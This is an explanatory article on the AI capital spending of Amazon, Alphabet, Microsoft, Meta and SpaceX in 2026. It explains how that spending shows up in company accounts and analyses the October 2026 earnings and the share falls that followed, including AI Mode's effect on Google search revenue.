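# Big Tech's AI capital spending and the October 2026 earnings before the post-midterm stock crash

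## What counts as AI capital spending, and how does it appear in company accounts?

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on assets that last for years, such as buildings and machines. For the largest American technology companies in 2026, this was mainly data centres, the warehouses of computers that run artificial intelligence. Between July and September, Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft and Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) together spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of these budgets. With SpaceX, they planned to spend up to $828 billion over the year. The four companies' results in late October showed that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had each spent more cash in the quarter than their businesses generated, and their shares fell. On 5 November, two days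 after the US midterm elections, the companies in the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy share index, lost about $2.5 trillion in market value.

Arguments about whether the spending will be profitable, and how far doubts about it explain the crash, rely on figures in company accounts. These figures follow accounting conventions, and several look alike but measure different things.

### Who spends, and on what

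Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are the hyperscalers, the companies that run computing at the largest scale. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft rent much of their computing capacity to other businesses. Amazon's rental business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had sales of $46 billion in the third quarter. Meta has built mainly for its own apps and AI models. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are smaller companies that rent out AI computing. They depend heavily on outside funding because they have no retail or advertising business to fund their spending. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, is included because it owns xAI, which develops the Grok models.

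Companies building a data centre first pay for land, a building, a connection to the electricity grid, backup power and cooling. Builders call the finished but empty building a warm shell. Companies then buy servers, the AI chips inside them and the networking equipment that lets thousands of chips work on one task. This equipment costs more than the building. Alphabet told analysts on a call quoted by Fitzgerald that about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and the other 35% to data centres. It expects the servers and networking equipment to last six years and the data centres seven to 40.

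The companies publish a total for capital spending and describe the AI share only in words. Amazon's planned $220 billion for 2026 also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). By Fitzgerald's count, AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's third-quarter spending, or about 65%, but AWS also runs many ordinary websites and databases. The growth in spending is probably a better guide to AI spending than the total. In its third-quarter release, Amazon (2026) reported that its purchases of property and equipment had increased by $94.8 billion over twelve months and attributed the increase primarily to AI.

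### How a company can report a profit and burn cash

A company's income statement subtracts costs from revenue to get profit, while its cash flow statement records money coming in and going out. The two differ on long-lived assets. The cash flow statement records payments for an asset when they are made, but accounting rules spread the asset's cost on the income statement over the years it is useful. Each year's share of the cost is called depreciation, and the number of years is the asset's useful life.

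A hypothetical company collects $10 billion a year from customers and pays $5 billion in wages, electricity and other running costs. Its operating cash flow, the cash the business generates before paying for new assets, is $5 billion. At the start of the year, it also pays $6 billion upfront for servers with a useful life of six years. Its free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex, is therefore minus $1 billion. The income statement spreads the cost of the servers over six years, so it deducts only $1 billion of depreciation that year, and the company reports a profit of $4 billion before tax and interest.

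If it bought no more servers, it would go on reporting $4 billion of profit a year and would have $5 billion a year of free cash. Suppose instead that it buys another $6 billion of servers every year, while its revenue and running costs stay where they are:

| Year | Cash spent on servers | Depreciation | Profit | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6bn | $1bn | $4bn | −$1bn |
| 2 | $6bn | $2bn | $3bn | −$1bn |
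| 3 | $6bn | $3bn | $2bn | −$1bn |
| 4 | $6bn | $4bn | $1bn | −$1bn |
| 5 | $6bn | $5bn | $0 | −$1bn |
| 6 | $6bn | $6bn | −$1bn | −$1bn |

Each year's purchase adds to depreciation until, in year six, the annual charge equals annual spending and profit has fallen to the level of free cash flow. Only new revenue can prevent this decline. The first year's accounts don't show whether the servers will bring in a great deal of new revenue or none, so negative free cash flow alarms some investors but not others, and a single quarter's accounts can't settle the disagreement. Profit also falls faster if the servers have a shorter useful life, which the company estimates itself and critics dispute. With a three-year life, the first year's charge would be $2 billion.

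Amazon's results for the second quarter of 2026 show how far profit and cash flow can differ. Amazon (2026) reported net income, the profit left after interest and tax, of $62.6 billion. Its operations generated $45.4 billion of cash and it spent a net $53.1 billion on property and equipment, so free cash flow was about minus $7.7 billion. Depreciation explains part of the gap, because the charge was only $20.0 billion, including some for items such as films and leased buildings, while new purchases of property and equipment were $54.2 billion. A larger part came from $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mostly from Amazon's stake in the AI developer Anthropic. Such gains raise profit without bringing in cash, so the cash flow statement subtracts them. Operating income, which excludes investment gains, interest and tax, was $27.5 billion.

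Amazon's balance sheet, which lists what the company owns and owes, includes the costs it has paid but not yet charged to profit. Its property and equipment grew from $357 billion at the end of 2025 to $446 billion six months later. That figure includes warehouses and delivery vans as well as servers. Apart from the land, Amazon will eventually charge nearly all of it to profit as depreciation.

### Leases and promises

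A company can also lease servers or buildings. A finance lease is a long lease that accounting rules treat much like a purchase in instalments. The asset goes onto the balance sheet and depreciates, but the company pays little or no cash when it arrives. Amazon counts the principal part of its later payments as debt repayments, which its definition of free cash flow excludes. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent, and its payments reduce operating cash flow when they are made. In the second quarter, Amazon took on $0.6 billion of assets under finance leases and $7.7 billion under operating leases.

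Companies also sign purchase commitments, which are promises to buy equipment, energy or capacity later. These do not count as capex when the company signs, and some never will, since electricity is a running cost. Alphabet told analysts that at the end of September it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, 18 times its capex for the quarter, and another $152 billion of leases that had yet to begin and other obligations. The *Commitments and Contingencies* note in Amazon's 2025 accounts listed $84.8 billion of unconditional purchase obligations and $96.4 billion of leases not yet begun. The two companies' figures are hard to compare because Amazon's are nine months older and leave out routine orders that it can generally cancel. The counterpart on the revenue side is backlog, meaning sales that a cloud company has under contract but has not yet delivered or recorded.

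### Why published totals disagree

Amazon's capex for the third quarter of 2026 went round the world as $75.9 billion, $77.3 billion and $78.7 billion. 金融界's *AWS连续六季加速，亚马逊却遭抛售* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, has both $75.9 billion and "more than $77 billion" within a few paragraphs. All three are defensible. Amazon's second-quarter release has a separate line for each ingredient and so makes it clear how they relate:

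| Measure | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases of property and equipment, minus proceeds from sales and incentives | $53.1bn | $75.9bn |
| Purchases of property and equipment | $54.2bn | $77.3bn |
| Purchases plus assets acquired under finance leases | $54.8bn | $78.7bn |

The lowest figure is what Amazon's managers call "cash capex", which is purchases minus proceeds. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) puts it at $43.2 billion for the first quarter, which matches Amazon's tables to the decimal. The third-quarter figure can be calculated from twelve-month totals. Net purchases were $210.7 billion in the year to September 2026, up $94.8 billion from $115.9 billion a year earlier. They were $169.0 billion in the year to June 2026. The $41.7 billion difference between the September and June 2026 totals is the amount by which cash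 capex in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded that of the third quarter of 2025. The 2025 figure was $34.2 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), so cash capex in the third quarter of 2026 was $75.9 billion.

The steps up to $77.3 billion and $78.7 billion are about $1.4 billion each. If the second quarter's pattern held, the first step is money that Amazon received from sales and incentives, and the second is equipment that arrived under finance leases. Both amounts are inferences from the gaps, but Fitzgerald supports the second by calculating that Amazon's spending rose 44% from the previous quarter, which matches a rise from $54.8 billion to $78.7 billion.

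The $75.9 billion figure measures the cash that went out and is the one used in Amazon's free cash flow. The $78.7 billion figure is closer to the value of the equipment that came in, but it is probably still too low, judging by the second quarter. In that quarter, the value of property Amazon had received but not yet paid for grew by $10.7 billion. None of the three measures includes this amount, which is many times larger than the differences between them.

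Industry-wide totals combine figures calculated in different ways. Meta's forecast for 2026 includes principal payments on finance leases, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026), so it counts a leased server gradually, as Meta pays for it. Fitzgerald's figure for Amazon counts the whole server when the lease begins. Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so the third calendar quarter of 2026 was the first quarter of its fiscal 2027. "Microsoft's 2026 capex" can therefore mean spending in fiscal 2026 or calendar 2026, which share only six months. Because spending is rising so fast, the calendar-year figure will be much larger.

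Customer prepayments are another source of disagreement. Some customers pay in advance for computing, and the provider can spend that money on equipment. Analysts studying demand for chips will want to include this spending, while those studying the strain on the provider may leave it out. In July the data company FactSet estimated 2026 hyperscaler spending at close to $800 billion, including finance leases and customer prepayments, EconoTimes reports. Fitzgerald added up the four companies' own forecasts the same month and got $720–745 billion. The two counts may also cover different companies.

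Free cash flow figures are also easy to misread because they can cover different periods. Amazon's headline figure in October, minus $42.4 billion, covers twelve months, while Alphabet's minus $9.1 billion covers three. Capex also leaves out some of the chips that companies pay for. Alphabet has begun to sell systems built around its own AI chips, and the inventory it builds up for those sales lowers operating cash flow but doesn't affect capex.

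### How quarterly results move share prices

Companies listed on an American exchange report results every three months. The large technology companies usually publish a release just after the New York market closes at 4 p.m. Within an hour or two they hold a conference call, where executives make prepared remarks and answer analysts' questions. Alphabet and Microsoft reported on Wednesday 28 October and Amazon on Thursday 29 October; Meta had reported the week before. Because shares trade after hours, their prices often react to the release before the call begins.

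Guidance is a company's public forecast of its own results or spending. Companies often give some of it in the earnings release and some on the earnings call, so the call matters as much as the release, especially for capex. The written guidance in Amazon's July release covered only the next quarter's sales and operating income. On the October call, chief executive Andy Jassy said he still expected the company to spend $220 billion in 2026.

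Analysts at banks and research firms publish forecasts, which FactSet and LSEG average into what the market calls expectations. A share price already reflects those expectations, because investors pay for the profits they think are coming. Good results that everyone foresaw give investors no new reason to buy, so the price moves on the difference between results and expectations.

Amazon's third quarter shows how small that difference can be. Sales were $201.9 billion, near the top of the $197–202 billion range the company had forecast in July, and operating income was $28.1 billion, above the forecast range of $22.5–26.5 billion. But analysts surveyed by FactSet had expected sales of about $202.2 billion and earnings of $1.97 a share, while actual earnings were $1.89, according to 金融界. For the fourth quarter, which includes holiday shopping, Amazon forecast sales of $240–247 billion, with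 a midpoint about $1 billion below the average analyst estimate compiled by LSEG. The shares fell by more than 7% in after-hours trading.

A 0.15% shortfall in sales can hardly explain investors' reaction by itself. They were responding to several surprises that arrived within about an hour of one another. AWS grew by 39.3%, when analysts had expected about 38%, and advertising grew by 12%, when they had expected 18%. Purchases of property and equipment also exceeded their forecasts. The share price reflects all of these surprises at once, so attributing a fall to AI spending requires further evidence, such as how the shares of companies with similar spending but different sales moved over the same days.

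## How much did the companies plan to spend, and did they raise their plans in October?

The hyperscalers had made their large increases to 2026 spending plans by July. In October, Meta raised the lower end of its range by $5 billion, Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion, and Amazon and Alphabet kept theirs. Together the four plans went from $720–745 billion to $720–740 billion, so full-year guidance had "fallen slightly", as Fitzgerald put it. Only SpaceX raised its 2026 plan by a large amount that month. Reports on the October results mentioned record quarterly spending alongside record annual plans, so a reader could easily conclude that the hyperscalers had just raised their plans.

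| Company | Capex in 2025 | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in July | 2026 plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $128bn | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | about $91bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $70–72bn (forecast) | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | about $35bn in the third quarter alone | $140bn or more (outside estimate) | about $175bn | about $170bn |
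| All four | | roughly $630–660bn | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

The plans in the table come from Fitzgerald's tally, and other accounts match most of them. D'Innocenzio gives the same figures for Amazon's plans, the first of which Amazon announced in February, and also reports its 2025 spending. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a summary of Meta's third-quarter release, gives the company's range as $135–145 billion. Alphabet told analysts on its October call that its range was unchanged. *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026) also lists all four October figures.

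The 2025 column is rougher. Alphabet's total is calculated from quarterly figures and growth rates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), which took them from the company's earnings presentation. Meta's is the forecast it gave in October 2025, as reported by the Houston television station KPRC (2025). On these numbers, Alphabet plans to spend more than twice as much as in 2025, Meta about twice as much and Amazon 72% more. KPRC also reported that analysts were forecasting $97 billion for Meta in 2026, apparently for capex, which is $38 billion less than the low end of Meta's current forecast.

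Microsoft's row is the least reliable because its January figure is Fitzgerald's own estimate. The jump to $175 billion by July partly reflects the error in that estimate, so the comparison is cleaner without Microsoft. The midpoint of the other three companies' combined plans rose from $505 billion in January to $557.5 billion in July and $560 billion in October, so about 95% of the increase had happened by July. The last $2.5 billion came from Meta raising the lower end of its range. Meta may not have decided to buy more, since with three months of the year left it could rule out the lowest spending totals it had allowed for in the summer.

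Journalists disagreed in July about whether Microsoft had raised or cut its spending plans. Hsiao (2026), in *Microsoft raises AI infrastructure spending outlook as Azure growth tops expectations*, reported an increase. On the same day, 网易's *微软电话会* (2026) reported that capital spending for 2026 had fallen "in disguise". Both could be right if they meant different periods, since Microsoft's fiscal 2027 had just begun.

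An accounting change may also have contributed. Microsoft had just lengthened the assumed lives of its data centres, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026). American accounting rules generally treat a lease as a finance lease when it covers most of the asset's remaining life, and companies commonly draw the line at 75%. A 15-year lease on a building with a 20-year life meets that test. If the company decides that the building will last 30 years, the same lease covers only half its life and may become an operating lease, which capex totals usually leave out. Capex would then fall even though the company was using the same building on the same terms. It is a guess that this happened at Microsoft, but it would fit the phrase "in disguise" and make the $175 billion hard to compare with earlier figures.

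The October cut had a different cause, late deliveries of computing capacity from outside suppliers.

### Where the $828 billion comes from

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, added up five companies' plans: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX. The total, $828 billion, is not far short of the roughly $1 trillion the United States is spending on defence this fiscal year. It uses the upper end of every range, and using the lower ends gives about $803 billion.

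SpaceX accounts for the whole difference between $828 billion and the $740 billion that other reports used. Unlike the other companies' figures, its $88 billion is based on a plan for a single quarter. On its 20 October earnings call, SpaceX said it planned to spend $35–40 billion between October and December (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Plans $35 Billion to $40 Billion in Fourth-Quarter 2026 Spending*, 2026). Added to the $48.1 billion it spent in the first nine months, that makes $83–88 billion for the year, at least four times the $20.7 billion it spent in 2025 (Phillips, *The Eye-Watering Sum SpaceX Spent Last Year Reveals What's Really Coming Next*, 2026).

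SpaceX's plan had changed sharply since the summer. In August its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, told investors to expect capital spending in each of the next two quarters to be similar to the second quarter's, Fortune (2026) reported. Second-quarter spending was $18.4 billion, so that guidance implied about $65 billion for the year. Third-quarter spending was close to the guidance, at $19.6 billion, but the company plans to spend about double that in the fourth quarter, which added roughly $18–23 billion to the year's total. Over the same weeks the midpoint of the four hyperscalers' plans fell by $2.5 billion, so Big Tech raised its 2026 spending plans in October only if SpaceX is counted as Big Tech.

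AI now takes most of SpaceX's capital budget. Its share was 61% in 2025 and 76% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Phillips's figures. In the third quarter, the segment that the company calls Super Intelligence accounted for 84%, or $16.4 billion. The remaining $3 billion or so was not directly for AI, but it distorts the companies' combined total less than Amazon's spending on warehouses and robots does.

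FactSet's July estimate of close to $800 billion is not directly comparable with the $828 billion total. It dates from when SpaceX was still guiding investors towards much lower spending, and it includes finance leases and customer prepayments, while the $828 billion follows each company's own definition of capex. The four-company range is the best of the three numbers for judging whether plans rose in October, because Fitzgerald compiled it the same way each time.

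### What the plans imply for the fourth quarter

The four hyperscalers spent about $210 billion in the third quarter, 22% more than in the second and 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. That brought their total for the year so far to over $515 billion. Subtracting each company's spending so far from its annual plan shows what it has left to spend in the last three months of the year.

| Company | January to September | 2026 plan | Third quarter | Implied fourth quarter |
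|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $132.0bn | $195–205bn | $51.4bn | $63–73bn |
| Meta | $85.8bn | $135–145bn | $34.9bn | $49–59bn |
| Amazon (cash capex) | $172.2bn | about $220bn | $75.9bn | about $48bn |
| Microsoft | about $119–124bn | about $170bn | $45.2bn | about $46–51bn |
| SpaceX | $48.1bn | $83–88bn | $19.6bn | $35–40bn |

To reach its full-year range, Alphabet would have to raise its spending by 23–42% in a single quarter. Its largest quarterly rise over the previous four quarters was 28%, at the start of 2026, and its latest was 14%. Another 28% rise would bring the year to about $198 billion, so the lower half of the range looks more likely.

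Meta's spending needs to rise more steeply, by 41–70%. That seems plausible because it rose by almost 60% between the first and second quarters, judging by Fitzgerald's totals and growth rates. Meta's managers also raised the bottom of their range with only ten weeks left in the year, which they probably wouldn't have done if they expected to fall short of it.

Jassy's forecast of "approximately $220 billion" refers to cash capex, which leaves about $48 billion for the fourth quarter. That would be 37% less than in the third quarter, though still about 25% more than in the fourth quarter of 2025. Either Amazon's spending will drop sharply, or it will exceed $220 billion by an amount the company considers within "approximately."

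Amazon's third quarter may have been unusual. By Fitzgerald's figures, its spending outside AWS rose from about $11 billion in the second quarter to about $28 billion in the third. If that is right, two-thirds of the company's increase over the quarter came from outside its cloud business, and a one-off purchase could explain a later fall in spending. But the evidence is shaky, because Fitzgerald also puts AWS at over 73% of Amazon's capex, which would leave about $21 billion for everything else.

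Microsoft's row is the four-company total for the year to date minus the other three companies' spending. It suggests fourth-quarter spending equal to the third quarter's or slightly higher. The third-quarter figure of $45.2 billion appears in EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). The same subtraction for a year earlier gives about $35 billion, so Microsoft's spending grew by about 30%, well below the headline growth of 84%. Meta's spending grew by 80%, Alphabet's by 114% and Amazon's by 118%.

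Fitzgerald expects a "blowout" fourth quarter at both Alphabet and Meta, and the companies' plans support this. The four companies' plans together imply fourth-quarter spending of $205–225 billion, barely more than in the third quarter, because a drop in Amazon's spending would offset most of the increases at the others. If the companies report another jump in combined spending early in 2027, Amazon will probably have exceeded its forecast.

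### The outlook for 2027

The companies' comments about 2027 pointed more clearly to higher spending. Amazon told analysts that it expected to "spend meaningfully more in 2027", and Alphabet said that it still expected its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald also quoted a comment from the calls that spending would "accelerate".

The word "continued" shows that Alphabet was repeating an earlier statement more than announcing a new plan. None of these phrases includes a number. The four companies would spend about $875 billion in 2027 if "significantly" means a 20% increase and almost $1.2 trillion if it means 60%, a difference larger than their combined capital spending in 2024.

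When an analyst asked how much capex Amazon's growth plans would take, Jassy called the amount "meaningful". He said it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but the opportunity was arriving faster than that. He expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and in his account that growth depends on having the capacity.

Outside forecasters expect spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four hyperscalers will probably spend that much together, barring a serious slowdown in the AI market. Quiroz-Gutierrez names Evercore and Bank of America among the banks that expect AI-related capex to reach the same level. CNBC reported forecasts of that size on 30 April, so the banks made them well before the October results and before the companies had finished raising their 2026 plans.

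If the four companies spent $1 trillion in 2027, their spending would grow more slowly than in 2026. It would rise 37% from about $730 billion, to an average of $250 billion a quarter, which is 19% above the third quarter of 2026. With SpaceX included, the five companies plan to spend $240–265 billion in the fourth quarter. Four quarters at that pace would total between $960 billion and $1.06 trillion, so the five would spend much less than $1 trillion in 2027 only if at least some of them cut back from their planned fourth-quarter level.

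### Dearer equipment or more computing?

Spending can rise because companies buy more equipment or because the same equipment costs more, and the difference affects returns. A cloud company that doubles both its spending and its capacity has twice as much computing to rent out. If half of the extra money goes to paying higher prices, the company has to charge customers more or accept a lower return.

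Memory chips are the obvious suspect. AI servers need a great deal of fast memory, and manufacturers take years to build new factories, so a surge in orders pushes up prices long before it produces more chips. The companies' capex totals do not separate price from quantity, but arithmetic sets some limits. Spending rose by 84% over the year to the third quarter, so average prices would have had to rise by 84% for the companies to have bought no more than a year earlier. Smaller price rises leave room for substantial growth:

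| If average prices rose by | the quantity bought rose by |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 23% |

These averages cover buildings and power equipment as well as servers, which reduces the effect of higher chip prices. For every $100 the four companies spent in the third quarter of 2025, they spent $184 a year later. If all four put 65% of their spending into servers and networking equipment, as Alphabet does, about $120 of that $184 went to equipment. If equipment prices also rose 30% while construction costs stayed the same, that equipment would have cost $92 at the old prices. Higher prices would then account for about $28 of the $84 increase, and additional equipment and buildings for the other $56. The 30% is an illustrative assumption, but even a price rise that steep would explain only about a third of the growth.

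Physical measures would settle the matter better, and the companies give a few. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September, measured by the electricity it is designed to draw, and aims for 2.5–3 gigawatts by the end of the year. That is an increase of 47–76% in three months, so a good part of its planned spending must be going to additional capacity. The price per gigawatt is hard to work out, because dividing the fourth quarter's budget by the planned addition gives anything from $27 billion to $50 billion, and some of the money will pay for rockets or for capacity that opens in 2027.

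D'Innocenzio reported that Jassy told analysts Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, and quoted him as saying customers were "gobbling it up". That is about 6,200 chips a day, or 570,000 a quarter. Calculating a growth rate would require the pace a year earlier, and even then a chip count wouldn't distinguish old chips from new ones. New generations of chips usually cost more apiece and do more work, so the price of a chip can rise while the price of a given amount of computing falls. Counting chips or gigawatts would then understate the growth in computing, because newer chips do more work per chip and per unit of electricity.

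Microsoft cut its expected 2026 spending by $5 billion because capacity was arriving late. Spending guidance can therefore change with the timing of purchases, even if prices and the amount a company wants to buy stay the same.

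## What did Meta, Alphabet and Amazon report, and why did their shares fall?

Meta, Alphabet and Amazon barely changed their 2026 spending plans in October, so increases in those plans can't explain why their shares fell. The companies gave new information about how much cash they had used up, how fast their advertising, search or cloud businesses were growing, and what they expected next. Meta's revenue beat analysts' forecasts, while Alphabet's and Amazon's fell short by about 0.2%.

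| | Meta | Alphabet | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported on | 21 October | 28 October | 29 October |
| Revenue | $64.6bn (+26%) | $127.6bn (+25%) | $201.9bn (+12%) |
| Revenue analysts expected | $63.3bn | $127.9bn | $202.2bn |
| Capex | $34.9bn | $51.4bn | $75.9bn |
| Free cash flow | −$2.1bn | −$9.1bn | −$42.4bn over 12 months |
| Free cash flow a year earlier | $10.6bn | $24.5bn | $14.8bn over 12 months |
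| Shares | up 5% after hours, down 6% the next day | down 12.6% the next day | down about 7% after hours |

### Meta: up in the evening, down the next day

Advertising brought in $63.1 billion, almost all of Meta's revenue. About 3.64 billion people a day used its apps in September, 3% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), so advertising revenue per daily user rose by about 22%. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, said in the company's results release (Meta, 2026), "Our investments are paying off." The rise per user is consistent with that, since Meta uses AI to choose which posts and adverts people see, but it could also have come simply from showing more adverts or charging more for them.

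Meta's operating income fell 37% to $13.0 billion because of a $9.9 billion charge for its August settlement with US state attorneys general, who had accused it of harming teenagers' mental health. Without the charge, operating income would have risen 11% to $22.9 billion. But costs would still have risen 36%, ten percentage points more than revenue, and Meta's operating margin would have fallen from 40% to 35%.

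The settlement does little to explain the negative free cash flow. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta will pay the states about $18 billion over the next decade, depending on cooperation from TikTok and YouTube. It probably paid little of that before the end of September. Its capex and free cash flow imply that operations generated about $32.8 billion in the quarter, nearly $3 billion more than a year earlier. Capex rose by $15.5 billion over the same period, which accounts for the whole decline in free cash flow.

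Zuckerberg's case for spending more rests partly on Muse, Meta's family of AI models and the assistant built on them. A week before the results, Meta released Muse Wonder, its first model meant to compete with the most advanced ones. Zuckerberg argued that the Muse models would become more than ten times cheaper to run, which would let Meta serve ten times as many requests with the same chips and offer the assistant free to billions of people. But Meta could also then serve today's requests with a tenth of the chips. Cheaper models therefore justify more servers only if use grows faster than the cost falls, or if Meta needs the extra chips for something else, such as training new models.

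Meta's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading, then fell about 6% the next day. The headline results can't explain the reversal, because investors already had them while the shares were rising. Investors also already knew that a New Mexico judge had ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica data privacy scandal, which was reported hours before the results. Meta plans to appeal.

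The company's forecasts were no worse than investors had expected. It forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $73–76 billion, with a midpoint above analysts' forecast of $73.75 billion. The midpoint of its new 2026 capex range, $140 billion, was almost exactly the average forecast that Melissa Otto, head of research at the data service Visible Alpha, had given before the results.

The remaining possible causes are the earnings call, investors' second thoughts about the accounts, and whatever else was moving the market that day. Of the three companies, the case that spending caused the fall is strongest for Meta, because it had no sales miss or soft forecast. Its free cash flow had just turned negative, from $784 million in the second quarter, and Otto had written that investors still wanted clarity on how the spending would benefit shareholders. But this argument relies on ruling out other causes,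 and the legal costs may have had a delayed effect. Without the settlement, Meta's operating income for the quarter would have been smaller than the New Mexico penalty alone.

### Alphabet: cloud doubled, search slowed

Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion, and its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Some of the growth came from selling complete systems, built around Google's own AI chips, that other companies install themselves. The cloud business's profit margin widened to 36.2%, though some analysts had feared that it had peaked in the second quarter.

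Alphabet's search revenue grew by 12% to $63.4 billion, after growing 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second. Analysts had expected 15%, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. The shortfall was about $1.7 billion. Alphabet's total revenue was only about $0.3 billion below expectations, so its other businesses, probably led by cloud, must have beaten expectations by about $1.4 billion.

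Earnings per share missed expectations by much more, at $2.12 against around $3.01, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026). An $8.7 billion loss on Alphabet's shareholdings in other companies took 55 cents off the figure. The independent analyst Luke Lango attributed the loss to Alphabet's stake in SpaceX and called it "accounting noise". If analysts had assumed no investment gains or losses, the other 34 cents of the shortfall remains unexplained. A $1.0 billion charge for two European fines would account for at most eight cents of that. Operating income, which excludes the investment loss, was up 30% from a year earlier but slightly lower than in the second quarter.

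Alphabet's free cash flow fell by $33.5 billion from a year earlier, with $27.4 billion of the drop due to higher capex and $6.1 billion to lower operating cash flow. Operating cash flow fell partly because Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine over its Android phone software, according to the quarterly filing cited in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Another $3.2 billion went into inventory, which Alphabet has been building up as it starts to sell chip systems. Without the fine and the inventory increase, free cash flow would have been about minus $0.6 billion. The fine won't recur, but inventory could keep growing for as long as chip sales do.

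*Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% to $283.82 on 29 October, their worst day since the company went public as Google in 2004. Alphabet lost $482 billion in market value, which many reports rounded to $500 billion.

Analysts disagreed about why Alphabet's shares fell. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors thought the cloud business had done well and wrote that "the problem is everything else", search above all. Lango thought investors sold because Alphabet was paying for its AI build-out with shareholders' money instead of its own cash. Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives thought the cloud result mattered more than a weaker search result, which would make the fall a mistake.

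Lango's explanation fits the timing poorly. Alphabet had raised money from shareholders in June, and its free cash flow was already minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter. Its October guidance on 2026 and 2027 capex contained nothing new. Gerut puts expected 2027 capex at $300 billion, so investors already anticipated a large increase. The cash shortfall grew by $3.2 billion, but the fine was larger than that increase.

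The search slowdown was newer, and it could greatly reduce Alphabet's value if it lasts. Suppose investors had expected search revenue to grow by 15% a year for five years and now expect 12%. Search revenue in the fifth year would then be about 12% lower than they had expected. If search makes up half of Alphabet's value, that would justify a fall of about 6% in the shares, and if it makes up three-quarters, about 9%. A full calculation would also need profit margins, interest rates and a view of what happens after year five. Still, a modest slowdown that persists could explain well over half of the fall, while one that ended after a quarter would explain almost none of it, because $1.7 billion is tiny compared with $482 billion.

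### Is AI eating into Google's search business?

Wagner described investors' fear as AI "cannibalizing the franchise". People might leave Google for other companies' chatbots, or stay but use Google's AI answers in place of searches that earn more from advertising.

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, responded to the fear that people are leaving Google by telling investors that AI features were increasing the use of search and that queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years. Query growth should be slowing if large numbers of people were leaving. Kanchwala reports in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* that queries in AI Mode, a version of Google search that answers in conversation, are about three times as long as traditional ones.

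The reply is good evidence about how much people use Google, but weaker evidence about revenue. People ask follow-up questions in a conversation, so the number of queries can rise without more people searching or more of them wanting to buy something. Chatbots could also be taking the most valuable searches, such as those for insurance or hotels, while the total keeps growing.

According to Alphabet's filing, paid clicks (clicks on adverts that advertisers are charged for) rose 8% in the third quarter, and the average price per click rose 4%. Together these give growth of about 12%, the same as the growth in search revenue. Over the first nine months, clicks rose 11% and the price also rose 4%, so clicks must have grown by 12–13% in the first half of the year. Nearly all of the slowdown in search revenue growth therefore came from clicks. Advertisers didn't start paying less per click, as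 they might in a weak economy or if clicks were producing fewer sales.

Queries were growing faster while clicks were growing more slowly. If queries rose by more than 8%, people clicked on fewer adverts per search than a year earlier. The comparison is slightly inexact because Alphabet's count of paid clicks also includes those in Gmail, Google Maps and the Play app store.

Google told investors that searches in AI Mode earn less than ordinary ones for now, and gave this as one reason for the slowdown in search growth (Southern, 2026, *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*). For AI Mode to slow growth, some of its searches must be replacing ordinary searches that would have earned more. If all of them were additional searches, they would lower the average revenue per search but still add to total revenue.

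This can happen even when people are searching more than ever. In a made-up example, a thousand ordinary searches earn $10 and a thousand AI Mode searches earn $5. If AI Mode's share of all searches rises from 5% to 15% in a year, average earnings per thousand fall from $9.75 to $9.25. Google then needs about 5% more searches to keep its revenue level. If searches grow by less than that, revenue falls even though usage has risen.

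How long the slowdown lasts depends on whether AI Mode can earn as much as ordinary search. Google extended AI Mode adverts to ten more countries in the same week as the results, so part of the gap may be because it had not yet sold adverts in many places. A conversational answer may also give people fewer reasons to click, and more adverts wouldn't necessarily fix that. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, judged that all but one of Google's reasons for the slowdown were temporary, and that AI Mode was growing faster than its earnings.

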